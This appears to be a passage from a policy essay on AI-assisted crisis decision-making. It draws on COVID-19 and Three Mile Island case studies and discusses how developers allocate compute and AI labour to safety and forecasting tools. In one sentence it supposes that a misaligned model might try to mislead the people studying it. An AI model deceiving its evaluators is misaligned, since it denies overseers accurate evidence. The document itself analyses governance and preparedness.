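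People also have to rehearse with the tool before the most dangerous phase. If Staw and colleagues are right that people under threat fall back on what they know best, a tool that nobody has practised with will probably go unused. Drills should include some wrong advice, because the radiologists' experience suggests that an unbroken run of good advice makes people careless. Drills could also help identify the leaders who rely on AI most, because in the puzzle experiments, people who accepted a lot of flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do the same in the second.

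A tool can calculate a probability during the emergency, but users need to know from its record how reliable its probabilities are. They also need practice acting on such numbers, since most people in the aircraft experiment paid little attention to how well tested the adviser was. An explanation written on the spot can't replace that record and practice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

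Short outputs need the least preparation, because a model can shorten its answer in seconds, though someone still has to ask it to. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) found that models gave long answers to people in distress, who are least able to take them in, although the study used simulated people. A screen layout that users have already tried would reduce the risk of leaving out something important.

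The tool can produce most of the rest during the six hours, including the summary of events, the transcript search, the forecasts for each option and the arguments on both sides. It couldn't do this work earlier because the work depends on what the model did that morning.

### When faster analysis shortens deliberation

In this example the deadline is fixed, but better tools could also bring deadlines forward. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets. Before 2026, units using it cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, and twenty people could match a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. At least some of the time saved went into acting faster, which helped the United States attack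 thousands of targets in a short period.

That would be dangerous in a confrontation between nuclear powers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that tempers can cool. If each government knows that the other can analyse a threat and respond within an hour, neither may feel safe taking six hours. Preparation could add to the problem, since Hermann expected people with a ready plan to consider fewer alternatives. Swaroop's participants kept deciding quickly after the time pressure ended, which suggests that a habit of quick decisions may also outlast an emergency.

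People may also deliberate longer with AI advice. The doctors in Cusacovich's study took longer with AI, perhaps because it gave them more possibilities to consider. If a tool finishes its analysis by ten o'clock, the head of research has five hours to question it instead of one. Whether people use the extra time depends largely on whether anyone gains by moving first. She gains little by deciding early to keep the model running, but a general who expects an attack may gain a lot by striking early.

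A company can protect time for deliberation with, for example, a plan that lets any senior engineer suspend a model at once but requires several hours and a second opinion before anyone restores its access. Leaders should agree to such a rule in advance, because they will be least willing to accept a delay once an emergency has begun. Rival governments would find this harder, since each would need to trust the other to wait.

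## Decision support built before crises and improvised during them

A company that wants good advice in an emergency can prepare for it in advance or improvise when the emergency comes. The five cases below show how each approach worked in past crises. They are not independent tests, because four come from the COVID-19 pandemic, which a public inquiry and forecasting researchers have examined closely.

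| Case | What existed beforehand | How long it took | How good it was | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, a UK trial of COVID-19 drugs | A national network for running trials in hospitals | 98 days from submitting the plan to the main result | Clear answers from a large randomised trial | Yes, doctors changed their treatment |
| US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Methods from forecasting influenza and other diseases | Launched in early April 2020 | Good on deaths, poor on cases during surges | Officials published it, but the effect on decisions is unclear |
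| UK scientific advice, early 2020 | An expert advisory group with little data | 61 days from its first meeting to lockdown | Good advice based on poor figures | Yes, but late |
| UK infection survey | Earlier surveys that supplied participants | Began in April 2020 and was large by October | Representative, but slower than test counts | Analysts relied on it, but governments still acted late that autumn |
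| Three Mile Island control room, 1979 | Instruments suited to normal running | Over two hours without finding a stuck valve | Misleading | Yes, operators acted on a false impression |

### A drug trial that started in nine days

In March 2020 doctors did not know which existing drugs would help hospital patients with COVID-19. RECOVERY, a trial run from Oxford, randomly assigned patients to one of four treatments or to usual care alone. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that the trial began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted its protocol. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives the later dates. The first patients joined on 19 March, and 11,303 had joined by 8 June. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, by about a third among patients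 on ventilators. The UK government approved the drug for this use the same day.

The trial built on existing infrastructure. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* notes that the National Institute for Health Research's Clinical Research Network, which already helped hospitals run trials, supported it. The researchers also used DigiTrials, a platform that combines patient data from across the health service. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* credits the platform with making patients easier to recruit and results quicker to analyse.

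Officials improvised as well. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* reports that regulators cut approval times for trials from months or years to days. The health secretary needed only a single notice to order the health service's data agency to share confidential records for work on COVID-19, because the regulations that allowed it were already in force.

### Forecasts that missed the turning points

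The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub built on large joint projects that researchers had run before 2020 to forecast influenza, dengue, West Nile virus and Ebola, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory launched the Hub in early April 2020. Research teams sent in forecasts every week, and the Hub combined them into an "ensemble" that the CDC published. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that modellers in England also combined their projections, using a method they already had.

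Even this quick start came too late for the first big decisions, since most US states had already told people to stay at home. The Hub also took time to grow. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) reports four eligible models in late April 2020 and an average of 41 a week in 2021.

Over 79 weeks, the ensemble's forecasts of deaths had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the previous week's number. Its 95% ranges, which should contain the true number 95% of the time, did so 90% of the time. But the models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead.

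The Hub's forecasts of cases were much less reliable than its forecasts of deaths, though they could have given more warning because people test positive before they die. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the reported case counts for states and territories fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges, even one week ahead.

The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, after they failed in several surges. It could see the failures because researchers were scoring the forecasts as results came in. Building evaluation into a tool from the start helps users learn when to stop trusting it.

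### Britain's first months

Britain had a standing body for scientific advice, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. Hallett (2025), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, notes in her report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that governments had typically used SAGE for short emergencies. During the pandemic it met 105 times in two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

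The scientists had very little data at first. Precise numbers of intensive care beds were hard to get in February, according to a summary of the inquiry's evidence by NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations. *Chapter 4* of the UK's technical report on the pandemic says that analysts had considerable trouble accessing even the most basic data. Downing Street staff relied on spreadsheets, phone calls and figures copied from scraps of paper onto whiteboards, openDemocracy reported from the inquiry's hearings.

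By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry he knew by that weekend that the government had to act. BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes the prime minister's chief adviser and a handful of staff working out a new strategy that same weekend. The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It cites modelling that suggests this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July.

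Poor data explains much of the delay before 13 March but less of the delay after it. The government also made its scientists' work harder. Graham Medley, who chaired SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that ministers had not shared their policies or said what outcome they would count as success, according to another openDemocracy report. New ministerial committees took over in mid-March, and for about two months it was unclear how scientific advice reached them.

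Better figures were still hard to interpret. Kevin Fong, a doctor who advised the health service, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that "data isn't information, information isn't insight". He worried that officials did not understand how much capacity hospitals had left, so he went to see for himself.

Some of what Britain improvised worked very well. In April 2020 the Office for National Statistics started testing a sample of the population, which avoided the bias of counting only people who sought a test. The survey recruited its first participants from earlier surveys and grew from about 4,000 people a fortnight to about 116,000 by October. Analysts were also lucky that certain laboratory tests missed one gene in some new variants. A missing gene could therefore indicate a likely variant much sooner than full sequencing, which sometimes took weeks.

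By autumn 2020, Britain had far better information than in March, but its governments were slow again. Advisers told the Welsh Government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and a two-week lockdown began on 23 October. In England, the government imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, and a second national lockdown began on 5 November. These delays are some of the best evidence in these cases that good information may barely speed up a decision.

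### The control room at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended but failed to close, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that if they had left the flow alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage, even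 with a valve stuck open.

Staff used the Three Mile Island control room every day. The President's Commission on the accident thought it might be adequate for normal running but called it "seriously deficient under accident conditions". So routine use alone doesn't prepare a tool for an emergency that requires something different from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that it later required plants to review their control rooms and add a display of the most important safety readings. It issued detailed requirements in 1982, three years after the accident.

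### Warnings that nobody used

Preparation can also produce a correct warning that changes very little. In October 2016 the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It found that the country's plans were "not currently sufficient" for a severe one. Local councils would have had to carry out much of the response. But according to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article for a local government magazine, the inquiry heard that the government kept the lessons from them. A similar US exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, revealed confusion about which federal agency would be in charge. The Covid-19 pandemic began within months, leaving little time to fix this.

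Engineers had given warnings before Three Mile Island too. The same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there also interfered with the emergency flow. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

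In both countries, the warning reached some people but not those who would have to act on it. Planners had also concentrated on a different emergency from the one that occurred. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports the inquiry's finding that Britain had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic. The nuclear regulator had focused on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks.

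Formal rankings of preparedness were also poor predictors of how countries fared against COVID-19, according to many analyses. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries, and both went on to have very high death tolls. Part of the mismatch may arise because richer countries have older populations and count deaths more completely. But a ranking can also record a country's laboratories and plans without showing whether its leaders will use them.

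### Why remembered cases mislead

All these cases are famous because of how they ended, so it is hard to learn from them how much preparation helps. Suppose 100 organisations each have a serious incident. Half are prepared, which cuts their chance of disaster from 40% to 10%. There will be 25 disasters, five of them at prepared organisations. Investigators who study only the disasters will find five plans that failed and miss the 45 prepared and 30 unprepared organisations that avoided disaster.

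Operators at Davis-Besse made much the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, but they were luckier. The plant was running at 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Few people outside the industry have heard of the incident.

Successes have the same problem. If none of RECOVERY's first drugs had worked, the trial would be much less famous, though its network and methods would have been just as good. Its finding that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients was also valuable, because many doctors were already using the drug. A fair test of decision support is whether it produced a correct answer in time, even a disappointing one.

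Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious than they were. An investigator can nearly always find a memo warning of the disaster, but rarely counts the memos warning of disasters that never happened. The evidence from Three Mile Island is stronger because a government study had estimated the risk of such accidents in 1974. The commission noted that the industry should have expected one by 1979, based on that study's figures.

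### What AI could supply quickly

The successful efforts had some combination of working data channels, people who already knew one another, routine use in ordinary times and legal authority. None of these was enough by itself. SAGE had trusted advisers in the spring but lacked data, and by the autumn Britain had good data but was slow to make decisions.

AI could build part of a data channel very quickly. It could write software to merge incompatible hospital records, or sort 100 alarms by importance. At Three Mile Island it might have detected that other readings contradicted the valve light. But it could not have recovered what an off-scale instrument failed to measure, or counted infections among people nobody had tested. An AI company that had not kept logs of what its model did would face the same limit.

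The RECOVERY timetable gives a rough idea of how much time faster analysis can save. Of the 98 days from submitting the protocol to announcing the result, nine came before the first patient joined and eight came after 8 June. If AI had reduced both to nothing, the result would have come 17 days sooner. The other 81 days went on enrolling patients and seeing who survived. Enrolling them twice as fast would have saved about 40 days, but the pace of enrolment depends on hospitals and on patients agreeing to take part. AI might have saved more time by suggesting better drugs, but those drugs would still have needed testing.

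Trust between people is harder to supply. The chief scientific advisers of the UK's nations had met every quarter before the pandemic, and Hallett thinks they and the chief medical officers worked together exceptionally well. Relations between political leaders were much worse. Mayors told the inquiry that they often learned of government decisions from the news, and the Local Government Association said that a lack of early consultation had weakened the schemes for contact tracing and protecting vulnerable people. An AI system could have told ministers whom to consult and summarised the replies in minutes, but it couldn't have made them willing to consult anyone.

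Routine use helped most when the emergency task closely resembled the ordinary one. In RECOVERY, hospitals enrolled patients, gave treatments and recorded what happened, as they already did in other trials. Influenza forecasting carried over less well, because a new virus and changing restrictions made turning points hard to predict. AI can simulate realistic emergencies for people to practise on, but they have to find time to do so beforehand.

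Legal authority is the feature that AI can do least about, and Britain's experience shows how easily an emergency law can be unsuited to a particular emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad emergency powers. On 2 March 2020, officials advised against using it because it was intended for crises that arrive without notice, whereas a pandemic was a "rising tide". They expected the peak in about eight weeks and thought there was time to pass a new law. Three weeks later, the government announced a lockdown while the new bill was still going through Parliament. It had to rely on a 1984 public health act because the bill contained no lockdown power.

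AI progress could easily be gradual too. A government whose emergency powers require a sudden event might be unable to use them while capabilities improve a little every month. Lawyers, perhaps with AI's help, could look for such gaps now and draft amendments in a few days, but legislators would still have to pass them.

An outside evaluator is in a similar position to RECOVERY's hospitals if it already has access to a company's logs, contacts among its staff and the right to report what it finds. If it has to negotiate access for each new model, it is closer to the analysts in Britain who spent the first weeks of the pandemic asking for data.

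### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pandemics had happened before COVID-19, so researchers had reasonable models of how a virus spreads and doctors knew how to run a trial. Hurricane forecasters have even more experience to draw on, with several storms each year. Nobody has been through an intelligence explosion, and people may prepare carefully for the wrong kind, as British planners did with influenza. A witness in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 10 October 2023* (2023) said that structures suited to a global financial crisis would have been completely wrong for COVID-19. The risk of preparing for the wrong crisis favours preparations useful in many kinds of emergency, such as keeping good logs and agreeing who may see them, over a detailed plan for one scenario.

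Most evidence about AI is also privately held. A developer may lose business or reveal secrets by sharing test results, whereas hospitals had no commercial reason to hide how many beds were full. A misaligned model or a rival government might also try to mislead the people studying it, which a virus doesn't do. Systems that worked well in 2020 could therefore fail in an AI emergency for reasons that mattered little in the pandemic.

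Decision-makers may also have more time to respond to advances in AI than to a pandemic. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many infections. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently grown by only about 5% a week. At that pace, decision-makers could improvise for a few weeks with much less harm than in a pandemic. This would not be true if automated research made progress much faster, or if a model was already causing harm.

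The strongest reason to expect improvisation to work better next time is that the tools would be improving. In 2020 the number of skilled analysts was roughly fixed, and they were exhausted. During the most dangerous phase of AI development, a government with access to good models could put the equivalent of thousands of analysts to work in a day. With such models, the British official who spent February 2020 trying to find out how many intensive care beds there were would have had plenty of help, but she would still have needed the hospitals to give her the numbers.

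## Who gets AI labour and compute while AI research is being automated

Once AI research is automated, computing power, or compute, replaces skilled people as the scarce input. Recruiting and training human researchers can take years, whereas anyone who has the model can copy an AI researcher for almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. A government can therefore put thousands of AI analysts to work in a day only if somebody sells it the compute to run them.

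According to Forethought, automated research needs compute for experiments and perhaps specialised training, as well as for running the AI workers. For example, a team improving a forecasting tool would have to make 750,000 forecasts to try 500 designs on 1,500 questions each. The finished tool will still compete for chips, because models often give better answers when they use more compute to answer each question.

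### The competing claims

| Claimant | Use of the compute | What it offers the people who allocate it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Designing and training the next model | A lead over rivals, and better AI workers for every other purpose |
| Paying customers | Running models for their own work | Revenue now, which pays for more chips |
| Alignment and security | Making models do what the developer intends, and protecting them from theft | Fewer incidents and cancelled releases, and less risk of catastrophe |
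| Defence against misuse | Screening out dangerous requests, and finding software flaws before attackers do | Less legal and political trouble after a release |
| Epistemic tools | Forecasting, checking claims and comparing options | Better decisions, though much of the benefit goes to people outside the company |

Some protective work already takes a lot of compute. In August, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Protective work can also produce results that a manager can count. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software.

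Advocates of epistemic tools will find it harder to produce a number like that, because nobody can count the bad decisions people avoided. They can point to time saved. According to the same report, the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a full day. But Cotra doubts that companies will choose such work unprompted. She told 80,000 Hours that they might prefer to use AI labour for ordinary products that people pay for, much as society today spends little on biodefence or moral philosophy. A company whose leaders wanted power might instead use it to build an enormous lead.

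### What developers have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to make later AI safe. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, none of them had said how much of their AI labour they would use for this when Cotra gave her interview on 20 October 2025. She imagined a company with AI workers equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and guessed that perhaps 100 of them would work on safety. That might be more than the company's human safety staff, but far too few to keep pace with everything else.

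In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team and said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have been a shrinking share of its total as the company acquired more. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of today's total will be about 0.7% of the total in three years.

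Anthropic has since published figures for its compute allocation, one of three measures of AI development proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If AI labour were split the same way, 6,000 of Cotra's 100,000 workers would do safety work, sixty times her guess.

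That comparison is somewhat too favourable to the company. The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, it excludes the compute used to serve customers, and Anthropic has not promised to maintain it. The share could also fall in crunch time, when capability research will offer a much larger advantage over rivals.

In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests donations to non-profits and payments to particular populations as possible uses. The fund could in principle buy AI labour for epistemic tools, and its shares would probably be worth most when such labour is most useful. But the pledge commits money rather than AI labour or compute, and the company will own the fund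 outright.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer seems to have promised to use a share of its AI labour or compute for safety while AI research is being automated, let alone for epistemic tools.

### What a share would buy

Suppose a company has Cotra's 100,000 AI workers, an epistemic tool takes 1,000 worker-years to develop, and the workers can divide this work perfectly. Once the tool is built, people need six months to see whether its forecasts come true and to gain confidence in it.

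| Share of AI labour | Workers | Development time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 years | 10.5 years |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5 weeks | about 7 months |
| 100% | 100,000 | 4 days | about 6 months |

If crunch time lasts twelve months, assigning 10% of the AI workforce to the tool delivers it with almost five months to spare, while assigning 1% delivers it six months late. Assigning the whole workforce instead of 10% saves only about a month. If officials already trusted an earlier version and could skip the six-month wait, 2% of the workforce would finish slightly sooner than the whole workforce would with the wait.

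These figures assume that the whole share goes to the tool. If a company puts 1% of its AI labour into protective work overall, and a tenth of that goes to epistemic tools, those tools will have only 100 workers.

Cotra gave two other examples of work that extra labour cannot speed up much. AI could quickly work out which agreement would suit both the United States and China, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. Hard theoretical problems can also require several insights in a row. A hundred AI workers may find the first insight sooner than one would, but until someone finds it, none of them can properly start on the next.

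### Whether outsiders could buy AI labour

If a foundation or regulator wanted its own AI workers, the leading company might refuse to sell access to its best model. The price might also be too high, because the company could use the same chips to train a more powerful model.

Cotra expects access to be fairly open when crunch time begins, because several companies had similar models when she spoke, and a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue its investors expect. She is much less sure about later. Suppose two companies follow the same path of progress, one month apart. While capability doubles every eight months, the leader is about 9% ahead. Once it doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable, and it may then have less to fear from competitors and more to gain from secrecy.

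Conditions in late 2026 look more like the beginning of her story. Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also went public that month, so it now has many more investors who want it to sell its models and who may object if it takes compute away from customers to build tools for regulators.

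Outsiders still can't count on having the newest model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and never sold access to it, and METR got ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release only because Anthropic chose to allow it. Outsiders' access lags by weeks or months, but a few months could be a large part of crunch time.

Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. It also said that the five developers' share might grow much larger within a few years. If it does, they may outbid everyone else for compute just as outsiders start to need large amounts of AI labour.

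Existing help for outsiders is small compared with the billions of dollars Cotra has in mind. NVIDIA has pledged computing worth \$250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits \$250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Researchers elsewhere can apply for free time on the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which has 80 A100 chips, a type NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Running all year, they provide about 700,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips, so the cluster could support at most about 230 attempts of that size a year, and fewer if the chips in Epoch's test were faster.

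### Ways to hedge against being shut out

Cotra suggested that a funder could own chips, rent them to businesses in ordinary times and take them back for protective work during crunch time. Owning the chips would protect the funder against high prices and shortages. But they are useless for protective work without a good model to run on them, and a developer that keeps its best model secret is unlikely to install it on someone else's hardware. The chips also age, as the A100 cluster shows.

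A simpler hedge is to buy shares that should rise with the demand for compute, such as NVIDIA's. Suppose the price of compute rises tenfold and the shares triple. A foundation that held cash can then buy a tenth as much compute as before, and one that held the shares can buy three-tenths. The shares fully protect the foundation only if they rise as fast as the price of compute, and they don't help if nobody will sell it compute.

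Access agreements deal with that problem more directly. A useful contract would have to cover the best model the company uses internally, since its best released model might be far behind by then. It would also need to set a maximum price and guarantee an amount of compute during shortages. These are the terms a company will most want to escape while AI research is being automated, and a customer may not be able to tell that a better model exists. An outside evaluator working inside the company could check, but would need permission to tell the customer.

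Even a funder with money and access might move too slowly. When Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, a junior staff member usually proposed a grant and persuaded a manager, and two to four layers of staff might consider it before approval. She said the organisation would need a different process for a billion-dollar grant. It could agree on one in advance, perhaps releasing the money in stages as particular warning signs appeared. But those signs could be misleading. Wiblin imagined a funder that spent \$10 billion responding to a false alarm and had nothing left for the real intelligence explosion. Fear of that mistake could also make a funder hesitate for months when the signs were genuine.

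AI's uneven abilities could add to the hesitation. If AI were excellent at mathematics and technical safety work but still bad at assessing grants, the funder's staff would not see from their own work that it was time to spend money on AI labour. Cotra recommended that funders regularly test how much of their grantees' work AI can do, and track what share of their spending goes on AI labour. At the time, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries.

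### Teams inside the companies

Outsiders would need these hedges less if the developers themselves built epistemic tools and shared them. Finnveden wrote for Forethought in 2024 that he could easily imagine leading AI projects doing this, but could also easily imagine them using AI almost exclusively for tasks such as technical research. He acknowledged that finding both plausible might only reflect his own ignorance, but thought it suggested that people could influence which one happens.

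He proposed starting teams inside AI companies to work on forecasting or other ambitious epistemic help, close to people who make some of the most important decisions. The teams could also use unreleased models and plan around coming improvements. If outside groups became uncompetitive because companies kept the best models internal, people in the companies would already be doing this work. Outside groups could get part of the benefit by consulting company staff early, so that someone inside would want to take over their projects later.

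In 2024, Finnveden's main doubts were that the technology might not yet be good enough to help, or that it might need a lot of tedious work, little of which would carry over to later models. Forecasting has improved greatly since then, which weakens the first doubt.

OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly could not get the compute the company had publicly promised it, even though one of its leaders was a co-founder. An epistemic team might have even less leverage, particularly if its forecasts counted against the company's plans. Inside teams could also give developers a large advantage over the officials who oversee them. Finnveden thought it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they could check one another. An inside team would therefore do most good if the company agreed at the start to share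 the team's tools.

### Securing a share

A company can promise a percentage of its compute now, but it may abandon the promise when it becomes hard to keep. Semafor reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The same argument would apply to a promise to divert a large share of compute from capability research.

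Committing early has some theoretical support. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules he tested that give each use a constant share, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. In his main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers these probabilities by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on his assumption that more compute reliably produces knowledge that makes AI safer, which people dispute.

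Cotra prefers gradual increases, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. A company at 6% could double its share three times and reach 48%, and its managers would learn at each step how to use the extra labour well. Outsiders could also see early whether it was keeping to the schedule. OpenAI made a four-year promise, and the public did not learn of the shortfall for ten months.

Some proposed schedules for committing compute to safety would start too late. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once a model reaches 205 on an index of AI capabilities, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at 210, and says that five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. At the recent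 pace, AI would go from 205 to 210 in about three and a half months. ptd concedes that the demand is too weak but considers it achievable and hopes it would set a precedent.

A law would bind every company, so none would lose ground to domestic rivals by complying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei also wants legislation. But Cotra thinks a law requiring half of all compute to go to safety would be very hard to enforce, because regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and go from team to team asking what people were doing. Wiblin suggested that companies sign a contract with one another instead, but Cotra expected antitrust law to be an obstacle.

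Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more practical scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every use of their chips and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies say don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor would check these reports. Companies might still cheat by mislabelling capability research or running it on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That could be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research, but in one of their examples all other research gets only 4% of compute, so with an error of that size an auditor might be unable to tell whether a small safety programme existed.

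Their definitions would also affect epistemic tools, because any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it helps safety too. The limit would probably apply to training a model to be a better strategist, but not to running an existing model to advise an official.

Limiting capability research doesn't by itself shift much compute to protective work. In Dean and Larsen's illustrations, capability research uses 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers therefore get about 32 of the 46 percentage points freed, leaving 14 for everything else, including protective work. A government that wanted more compute to go to protective work would have to require it or pay for it.

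Cotra sees redirecting AI labour as a way to pause partially. By default, nearly all AI labour in crunch time might go into making more and better AI. In a complete pause none would, and companies could choose any point in between. She would rather have a decade of slow progress than a ten-year stop followed by a sudden jump. Amodei (2026) likewise wants to slow down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

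Anthropic has taken two small steps in this direction. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. If it trained such a model every two months, its newest model would be free for other work for about twelve weeks a year. But the rule, as Lotz describes it, only forbids capability research, so Anthropic could use the model during those weeks to improve forecasts for regulators, or leave it idle.

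### Whether epistemic tools need a reserved share

Epistemic tools may need so little compute that nobody has to reserve any for them. Hobbyists built most of the best forecasting bots in Metaculus's spring contest. In work by Kirgis and colleagues, agents attempting original research each had \$3,000 for model use and spent less than half of it. A thousand projects on that budget would cost \$3 million.

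Giving the finished tools to officials might not cost much either. If 10,000 officials each asked 20 questions a day, 250 days a year, at \$1 per answer, the bill would be \$50 million a year, the same as the average yearly value of NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers. A large government could pay ten times that if compute became much more expensive. On this view, campaigning for a percentage of a company's chips wastes effort that advocates should spend getting officials to use the tools.

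The argument is convincing for running tools that already work but weaker for improving them, because automated experiments and specialised training could use far more compute than answering officials' questions. Yet where nobody can reliably score the answers, as in moral philosophy, extra compute might mostly produce more persuasive mistakes. So a large reserved share of compute would help most with tools whose results people can check, and those are the tools companies and investors are most likely to fund anyway.

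Needing little compute also doesn't guarantee access to a good model. The officials in this example could easily afford their \$50 million bill and still be getting advice from a model several months behind the one used by the company they regulate. A modest guaranteed quota on the company's best internal model could help them more than a large budget for the models it chooses to sell.
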